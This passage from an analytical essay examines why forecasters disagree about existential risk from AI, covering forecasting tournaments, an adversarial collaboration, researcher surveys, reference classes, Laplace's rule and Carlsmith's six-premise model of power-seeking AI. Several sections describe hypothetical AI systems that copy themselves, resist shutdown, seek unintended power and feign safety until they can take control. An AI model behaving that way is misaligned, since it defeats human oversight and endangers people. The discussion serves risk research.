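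It's harder to tell how much of the gap comes from different expectations about the speed of progress. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour. The superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, up from their earlier 0.225% for extinction by AI, and the AI experts went from 2% to 6%. Hadshar concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate. But the follow-up question, as she quotes it, asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% and 6%, without any assumption about AI, so the increase may come mostly from the change of question. Either way, the AI experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed advanced AI.

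The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One had worked with about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames, and often waited more than a week for feedback. By then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls. A reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

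People with high reciprocal scores, meaning they were good at predicting other people's forecasts, gave lower risks. The five AI experts who scored in the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by AI, below the superforecasters' 0.38%. This favours the lower numbers if high scorers are also more accurate about the distant future, but nobody knows whether they are. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may simply know one another's views.

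### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller and more intensive project than the tournament. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and it should have done better if the tournament failed because strangers were exchanging hurried notes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project.

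For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

They were forecasting existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", with the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years (Matthews 2024, in Vox). This definition is narrower than most people's, and it excludes a future in which a large and prosperous humanity has permanently lost control to AI.

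The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments made during the project had not changed their forecasts, so even these small changes overstate how much participants persuaded each other. Because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, the medians don't show how common either view is.

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the two sides still disagreed because they had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried hard enough. They found moderate evidence against both explanations, since the groups could summarise each other's arguments well during the project and in follow-up surveys. Karger said in the interview that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. That is a reasonable reading, but nobody has tested it.

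### How much a crux could change

The main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of catastrophe. Most would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated the probability of each answer and what their forecast would become if they learned it.

The project used these numbers to calculate a question's "value of information", which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute published a worked example with its data, in which a forecaster called Eve gives AI doom a 3% chance. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but she would stay at 3% whether or not it happened. The question therefore has no value of information for her, however serious the attack would be.

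A second measure, the "value of discrimination", is how much the answer to a question would narrow the disagreement between two people. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said such a finding would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. This tenfold increase would close less than one percentage point of a gap of about 25 points.

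An example with invented numbers for the concerned side shows why the gap is hard to close. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25%, thinks the finding is 30% likely, and would move to 32% if METR made it and 22% if it didn't. The sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, so they are 24.9 points apart. If METR makes the finding, the sceptic moves to 1% and the gap widens to 31 points. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to about 21.9. The sceptic is nearly sure there will be no such finding, and so expects the gap to shrink by about 2.9 points, almost entirely because the concerned person will lower their forecast. The concerned person expects it to shrink by only about 0.3.

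The same holds more generally. People's forecasts already average over the answers they expect, so they can't expect an answer to move their forecasts up or down on average. If one person's forecast will be higher than another's whatever the answer is, they can expect the gap to shrink only to the extent that they disagree about which answer is likely.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes would close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, or about 5%. They think that probably no single question could bring people who disagree this strongly much closer, because if one existed, they would already disagree less. By 2030 the participants will know the answers to dozens of questions, but the researchers didn't ask how the answers depend on one another, so nobody can say how much they would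 narrow the gap together.

The two groups' best cruxes also differed. The concerned group's were mostly about whether alignment research would succeed, though a year-long war between major powers also ranked high, perhaps because it would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views where theory had not, so the AI incidents of 2026 may also be cruxes. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities mattered little to either group, though they take up much of the public debate.

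### Where the groups agreed and where they split

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The project defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. Sceptics who expect AI this capable must doubt the danger for reasons other than AI staying weak.

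The two groups also gave similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Many sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. Karger takes the similar long-term forecasts to mean that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. The groups' median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future support his view, at 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

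However, the thousand-year question also covered outcomes less severe than an existential catastrophe. If the sceptics' 30% risk were spread at a constant rate, the chance of such an outcome before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than twenty times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe by then. Either they expect almost all the danger after 2100, or they think humanity could recover from most of the bad outcomes. The medians don't distinguish between these explanations, which have quite different implications for what to do now.

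Rosenberg and colleagues found four specific disagreements. The groups disagreed about how long AI will take to go from "powerful" to far beyond humans in every relevant domain. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, and thought an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every living person would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger.

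These rested on different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics thought rapid extinction was unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as humans driving large mammals extinct on most continents.

The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the study suggested that this might follow from their position, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to past trends. Another accepted this explanation but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

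The concerned group's summary of its own view began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. A third reader pointed out that the sceptics' summary of that view omitted this claim. Suppose the outcome depends on five independent conditions, each with a 50% chance. If catastrophe requires all five, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires all five, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. A sceptic who distrusts arguments with many steps is assuming that catastrophe requires all five. The groups could still have understood each other's separate arguments well, but the sceptics may have missed the assumption that led the concerned group from its arguments to a high probability of catastrophe.

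### What AI researchers know of the arguments

The participants in both projects had plenty of time to study the case for concern, but most AI researchers haven't, and some of their disagreement might come from being unfamiliar with it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Around two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom he had found through the fellowship that funded the survey.

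Field asked how well they knew four concepts from AI safety:

| Concept | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than their overseers | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: agents with different goals seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
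| Coherent extrapolated volition: giving AI the goals humanity would have if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew the term at least fairly well. Respondents could also know the idea without knowing its name. Most were unfamiliar with the term, yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI.

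Respondents who knew the concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Part of that 5% may come from the safety researchers, who know the terms and are far more worried than everyone else.

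Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The cause could equally run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. In a small experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, including an excerpt on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None had a statistically significant effect on their views. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

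The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on this point, because its sceptics studied the arguments and barely changed their views. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers have no firm view, and newcomers in the Harvard audience did change their views after first encountering the arguments. But unfamiliarity can't explain scepticism that remains after two weeks' worth of full-time study.

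### Private evidence, motives and peers

Both groups had the same reading and could restate most of each other's arguments, so they probably disagreed because they weighed the evidence differently, not because one side had seen more of it. If the concerned experts had private information about what AI systems would soon be able to do, their short-term forecasts should have been different. But in the tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions. The concerned experts could still have had private evidence on matters those questions didn't cover, such as how well alignment research is going inside AI companies, and alignment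 was what the concerned group most wanted to know about.

The participants may also have been defending what they already believed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the tournament's lack of convergence is puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely as the risk of being proved wrong fell. As support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

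The first observation is weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely believes that the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain without bias. People who have spent months reading other participants' reasons should know roughly how worried those participants are, so their overestimates suggest that they mostly listened to people who agreed with them.

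One reader of the adversarial collaboration argued that the incentives were lopsided, because AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters have a reputation for sober judgement, and some may feel that a high forecast of extinction would damage it. Giving such a forecast would also mean admitting that a method they are proud of, starting from how often things have happened before, had misled them on the most important question they had been asked.

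Participants in the tournament who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which motives specific to AI don't explain. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that domain experts put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, while superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The experts' figure is 7.4 times the superforecasters', close to the ratio of 7.9 for AI. An AI researcher who exaggerates the danger of AI to feel important has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of nuclear war. A general difference in how fragile people think the world is would explain both results. Recruitment might also explain them, since 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, where people hear about many kinds of extinction risk.

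Scholars in other fields also sometimes keep their beliefs after working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had done so reported some change in their beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Several of them had run studies together, which gave them new results to respond to, whereas participants in the AI debates mostly had old arguments and forecasts.

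For both groups in the adversarial collaboration, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Giving weight to peers' views can be reasonable, because if several careful people who share your assumptions change their minds, they have probably noticed something you missed. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, an argument that each of them privately finds fairly convincing may not persuade any of them.

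## Historical frequencies and comparison cases

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from what happened to other animals when humans arrived. Their median forecasts for 2100 were 0.12% and 20% respectively, partly because they disagreed about which past events were relevant.

### From a frequency to a forecast

An event's base rate is its frequency within a reference class. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes but thinks it would be arrogant to rule an eruption out, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or roughly 1 in 700,000 per year. His answer is therefore about 700 times too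 high, an error he could have avoided by starting from the base rate.

A forecaster then adjusts the base rate for whatever has changed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* uses the long record of natural plagues to get a rate of about 25% per century, or 20% from the 2022 tournament to 2100. Medicine is better now than in most of those centuries, so the forecast should probably be lower. Forecasters have to judge how much lower, though anyone can check the starting rate.

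The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the foundations for a formal version of this method. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes how a planner finds similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. The planner doesn't try to predict specific problems. This would suit AI well, since nobody can list everything that might go wrong with it, but the method needs similar past projects.

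### Asteroids and terrorist attacks

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a calculated probability for asteroids because astronomers have physics as well as a long record of small impacts. The record alone wouldn't be enough, as terrorism shows. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that attacks become rarer in a regular way as the death toll rises. titotal extended that trend to an attack that kills everyone and got a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years, a figure he advises readers not to take seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation extends it over seven more. A slight downward bend in the trend would make the probability at least a thousand times smaller, and the slope changed a lot even within the 50 years of data.

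Astronomers have a reason to expect their curve to continue, because similar physical processes produce small and large asteroids. We have no similar reason to think that a group able to kill everyone would be a scaled-up version of a group able to kill a hundred people. Even for asteroids, the calculation covers only the impact, and as titotal points out, nobody has data on whether humanity would manage to deflect a large one.

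Past deaths are a worse guide to future risk for AI than for terrorism. AI has caused too few deaths to show a trend, and titotal expects that any trend would imply a very low chance of extinction. But such a trend would describe only the systems people have used so far, and the worry is about later ones.

### The rule of succession

Humanity has never gone extinct, so the observed frequency of extinction is zero, and a forecaster who used it directly would arrive at Huang's 0%. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a less extreme answer. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) state in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* that if all n cases observed so far have had some property, the probability that the next case will have it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For example, someone who has seen the sun rise three times, and knows nothing else about it, should give tomorrow's sunrise a probability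 of 4/5.

For n years without a catastrophe, the chance that the next m years are also free of one is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because everything in between cancels. The chance of a catastrophe in those m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1). From 2026 to 2100, m is 74, and the answer depends on when the counting starts:

| Start of the count | Years without a catastrophe | Chance of one by 2100 |
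|---|---|---|
| Origin of humans, about 300,000 years ago | 300,000 | 0.025% |
| 1800, during the Industrial Revolution | 226 | 25% |
| 1956, when AI research began as a field | 70 | 51% |
| 2000 | 26 | 73% |
| 2026 | 0 | 99% |

Every row applies the same formula to the same fact, that no catastrophe has happened. The results for 1956 and for the origin of humans still differ by a factor of about 2,000, so none of the rows is an estimate of the risk.

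The long count is some evidence that natural disasters rarely wipe out a species like ours, although nobody could have been around to record the opposite result. It is almost no evidence about AI, which didn't exist for nearly all of that time. Starting in 1956 leaves out the years without AI research, but it still includes years when AI systems, such as the chess programs of the 1970s, couldn't have killed everyone. The count should therefore start when the first system capable of causing a catastrophe appears. This start date fits the question best, but the rule then gives its least plausible estimate, 99%, because such a system has appeared either recently or not yet, so n is close to zero.

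Laplace's rule gives poor estimates because it assumes a 50% chance of the event in the first year. It would have given a 91% chance of AI catastrophe within ten years if applied in 1956. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* found the same flaw when using the rule to forecast the arrival of human-level AI. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* discusses the flaw for nuclear war and proposes replacing the 50% with a figure from reference classes or, failing that, common sense. According to Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, the rule does worst when the event is expected to take a long time to happen and the record is short, as it is for AI.

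Davidson's version assumes a first-year chance of 1/N, which changes the formula to m/(N + n + m − 1). If the count starts in 1956, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 17% by 2100, and 1 in 10,000 gives 0.73%. The 70 years without a catastrophe lower the second figure only from 0.735% to 0.730%. The record is too short to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one, so the result depends almost entirely on N.

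Davidson chose his values of N partly by looking at other ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to build. He estimated an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, and thought anything from 1% to 18% was plausible. A forecaster of catastrophe also needs comparable cases, but it's much less clear what they would be.

### Species, technologies and accidents

The concerned group compares the risk from AI to what humans did to other species. People wiped out large mammals without needing to hate them. An AI that sought land or energy for its own purposes might be just as indifferent to us, and we might be no more able to foresee its methods than mammoths were to foresee spears.

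AI developers try to design their systems, choose the systems' goals and test them before release, whereas the animals that died out had no such control over humans. Much of the disagreement between the concerned and sceptical groups is about whether developers will succeed. Rosenberg and colleagues also quote a sceptic who pointed out that nobody has tried to hunt down every last cockroach. All the extinctions in the comparison followed the arrival of a single species, humans, so they aren't independent tests of what superior intelligence does. The extinction rate also depends on which animals the forecaster counts, since large mammals fared far worse than insects. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arose.

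The comparison with gorillas is better evidence that humans could lose power to AI than that they could go extinct. Gorillas are still alive, but their future depends mostly on what humans decide. Some forecasters have also used the overall extinction rate of animal species, which is even less relevant because most extinctions have causes unrelated to intelligence.

Past technological revolutions look much more reassuring. They changed work and society, as AI might, but new machines took decades to spread and humans remained in charge of them. The sceptics expected AI to be adopted slowly too. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, the median answer was 2% among the sceptics and 43% in the concerned group, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant.

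However, a steam engine has no goals and can't improve its own design. It is also unclear how faster growth would affect the danger. Of the 22 participants, ten thought growth above 15% would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four expected no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

Industrial accidents are a useful comparison because industrial companies, like AI developers, run complicated systems under commercial pressure without fully understanding them. Some of these accidents kill many people, but investigators can usually find the cause and prevent a repeat. Unlike a chemical plant, an AI might be able to copy itself to another site or resist being shut down. If it could do either, the first serious accident might leave nobody able to learn from it.

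Sceptics also cite failed predictions of doom, such as Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Y2K is an awkward example because programmers spent years fixing the fault beforehand. Predictions of extinction are an even worse reference class, because nobody would be left to record one that came true, so the recorded failure rate is bound to be 100%. The many false alarms do show that people predict doom easily, so a prediction is weak evidence of danger unless the reasons behind it are good.

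Experts have also made the opposite mistake, declaring new technologies impossible shortly before someone built them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites flight and spaceflight as examples, and explains that showing one design will fail isn't enough, because someone may succeed with a design nobody has thought of yet. The paper still reaches the very low forecast in its title. These cases are a good reason not to assume that powerful AI is impossible, but the sceptics in the collaboration already gave it a 90% chance by 2100. They doubted that it would kill everyone, and past inventions such as aeroplanes offer little guidance on that question.

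### Whether any class is close enough

Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. They argue that none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. They accept that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative lessons. In the new introduction to their essay on AI as Normal Technology, they say they generally favour numerical forecasts and note that Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

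The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock thinks seemingly unique events can be compared with others. His example is whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock’s 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* says that "nothing is 100% unique" and recommends asking how often things of this sort happen in situations of this sort.

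Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class for AI a matter of degree, but they think AI extinction is much further from past events than anything Tetlock discusses. Tetlock's advice partly supports them, because his first commandment is to avoid questions so cloudy that even sophisticated statistics can't beat a chimpanzee throwing darts. He doesn't say in the commandments whether AI extinction is one of those questions.

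*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who must make a decision have to work with rough, contested probabilities. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned NASA had no large statistical trials to draw on either. This is a good argument against ignoring a risk just because nobody can calculate it, but the Challenger engineers could at least examine damaged seals from earlier flights of the same vehicle.

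One event can belong to many reference classes, which give it different probabilities, as the philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026). *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem. Forecasters who rely on judgement therefore face it too. The problem is worse for AI than for car insurance because the reference classes used for AI give such different probabilities.

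Many of the concerned participants thought that AI would change the world too much for base rates to be useful. One concluded only that conflicting reference classes should make people doubt any extremely confident starting point. This milder view is easier to defend, because the group's own starting point, the fate of other species, is also a reference class, and rejecting all base rates would mean rejecting that one too.

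### What history gives the sceptics

Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Human extinction seems extraordinary given that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. But judging by other species, it also seems extraordinary that humans would keep flourishing alongside something much smarter than they are.

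The rule of succession would produce the forecast of 0.12% by 2100 from a record of about 60,000 years without a catastrophe, most of them before farming began, and the forecast of 20% from a record of about 300 years. Neither group derived its forecast this way.

New technologies usually spread slowly, and predictions of doom have a poor record, so it's reasonable to be suspicious of anyone who expects extinction within a few years. But this history doesn't support a forecast as low as the sceptics' 0.12% unless the forecaster is also nearly sure that AI won't resemble the arrival of a more intelligent species. Suppose catastrophe by 2100 would be 30% likely if it did. A 1% chance that the comparison is right would then add 0.3 percentage points, more than twice the sceptics' whole forecast.

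A sceptic could reply that 30% is too high for this century because AI won't displace humans until much later. That may be right, but it also relies on a comparison, with the slow spread of earlier technologies. A better reply is that anyone can invent a frightening analogy and ask for a 1% probability out of humility, which is how Ed went wrong about Yellowstone. An analogy deserves weight only if there is evidence that AI resembles it in relevant ways. That evidence is even more necessary for the concerned group's 20%, because the arrival of humans is a single case and the animals that died out had no part in making us.

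## Models that multiply the steps to catastrophe

A forecaster who distrusts every historical comparison can instead reason forward from the present, for example with a decomposition model. The forecaster breaks the path to catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities.

The best-known model of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

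### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers only one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems take power that nobody meant them to have and humanity never gets it back. He worries about what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world well enough to work out what they could gain from power over people and resources. AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, makes plans, but it isn't an APS system because its model of the world covers nothing beyond the board.

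Each probability in his argument assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Probability | What the number rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | His forecast of AI progress, informed by other people's models and surveys |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | His expectation that planning and strategic awareness will help with many tasks |
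| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | The difficulty of controlling a trained system's objectives, set against testing, monitoring and regulation |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Pessimism about international coordination, set against the warning that smaller failures would give |
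| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | A sense that the situation would be dire by then, but that people might still recover |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Very little analysis |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith could draw on other people's work for premise 1. In Ajeya Cotra's model, which starts from the computing power of the human brain, the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was above 65%. AI researchers in an earlier survey had put the chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2066 at over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording. For premise 6 he had only his own view, and he writes that he hadn't thought about it very much.

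The longest part of Carlsmith's report is about premise 3. Developers train a system by selecting for good behaviour, and they don't directly choose or understand its objectives. He therefore expects that building a system with no tendency to seek unintended power would be very difficult. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, and he thinks achieving that might not be so hard. Developers can limit those situations, monitor the system, and select strongly against any attempt to gain power that they see in training. A system could pretend to be safer than it is, but he considers that a fairly specific behaviour that people will be looking out for. He doesn't put a number on any of these considerations, and his 40% is an overall impression of them.

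He acknowledges that the result is unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The note about the increase to more than 10% gives no new values for the premises, but modest changes would be enough. The total would double if premises 1 and 4 rose to 74%, premise 2 to 91%, and premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 46%, a difference few people could detect in their own confidence.

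### Superforecasters on the same premises

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of a draft of the report from more than a dozen people, including Nate Soares. Open Philanthropy also gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review it and estimate the same premises. Twenty-one of them first worked alone. They then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could make a final update in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows them beside his own numbers, with the product of all the premises up to that point:

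| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

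Carlsmith and the superforecasters give similar estimates, between 10% and 14%, of the chance that AI systems seeking power will do over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. If that happens, Carlsmith sees a 40% chance that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power, which is eight times the superforecasters' figure.

A trillion dollars in damage is far less severe than the end of human control. Carlsmith equates it to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. He also expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to cut back on nuclear power. These are good reasons for a figure below 40%. He stays at 40% because these responses could fail. AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from the failures, safer systems might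 be too expensive to compete with riskier ones, and a system with long-term objectives might behave well until it had a good chance of taking control.

Unlike the other disagreements, the one over premise 6 is largely about ethics. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that a permanent loss of human power would count as an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer to forecasters on that. The AI Impacts question counts such a loss as part of the outcome, which makes premise 6 true by definition. With premise 6 at 100%, the product of the superforecasters' estimates would be 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

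When the superforecasters estimated the chance that all six premises are true, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. Some of the difference may come from using medians. Suppose three people estimate two steps, and the first says 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But multiplying each person's own estimates gives 9%, 9% and 1%, which have a median of 9%.

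Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. If it did, they saw a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, so much of the risk they see may come after Carlsmith's cut-off date.

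The exercise didn't change Carlsmith's view much. He found the written reviews mostly unpersuasive, and he doubted how much a good record on shorter-term questions should count for a forecast about 2070. But he conceded that superforecasters may be better at weighing the considerations, a skill that might not show in their written reasons.

### The number of steps and how they depend on one another

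Small differences in the inputs of a model like this become large differences in the total. If a catastrophe takes six steps and each has the same probability, the totals are:

| Each step | All six steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

Six steps of about 61% each would multiply to Carlsmith's total. Two people who both think each step is more likely than not can reach totals that differ by a factor of eleven if one puts every step at 60% and the other puts every step at 90%.

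The number of steps can also change the result, and it is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers roughly the same argument but treats misaligned goals and the pursuit of power as separate steps. If a forecaster gives 80% to anything that sounds likely, the total is 51% with three steps, 26% with six and 7% with twelve. Splitting a step shouldn't change the total, so a forecaster who splits an 80% step into two equal parts has to give each part about 89%, and people may be reluctant to go that high. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

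Carlsmith tried to check for it by restating his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is a weak check, because he had the six-premise version in mind and deliberately kept the numbers consistent. His better reply, which he also gave in the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that someone who estimates the chance of catastrophe directly, without splitting the claim into premises, may overlook how many things have to happen first.

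Forecasters can also go wrong by treating the steps as unrelated. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps to catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true should give each step 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true chance of all six is about 27%, because there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, and in that case all six happen with a probability of 53%. A forecaster who estimates each step assuming the earlier ones have happened gets the right answer by multiplying 50%, 82%, 89% and then roughly 90% three times. This method is sound, but people have to imagine a world in which several alarming things have already happened and estimate the next step as someone living there would.

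Dependence between the steps can also lower the total probability. A trillion-dollar disaster would be evidence that AI is hard to control, which would raise the estimated probability of further disasters, but it would also frighten governments into acting to prevent them. Carlsmith and the superforecasters may disagree about premise 5 partly because they expect different effects to dominate.

### The average and the typical result

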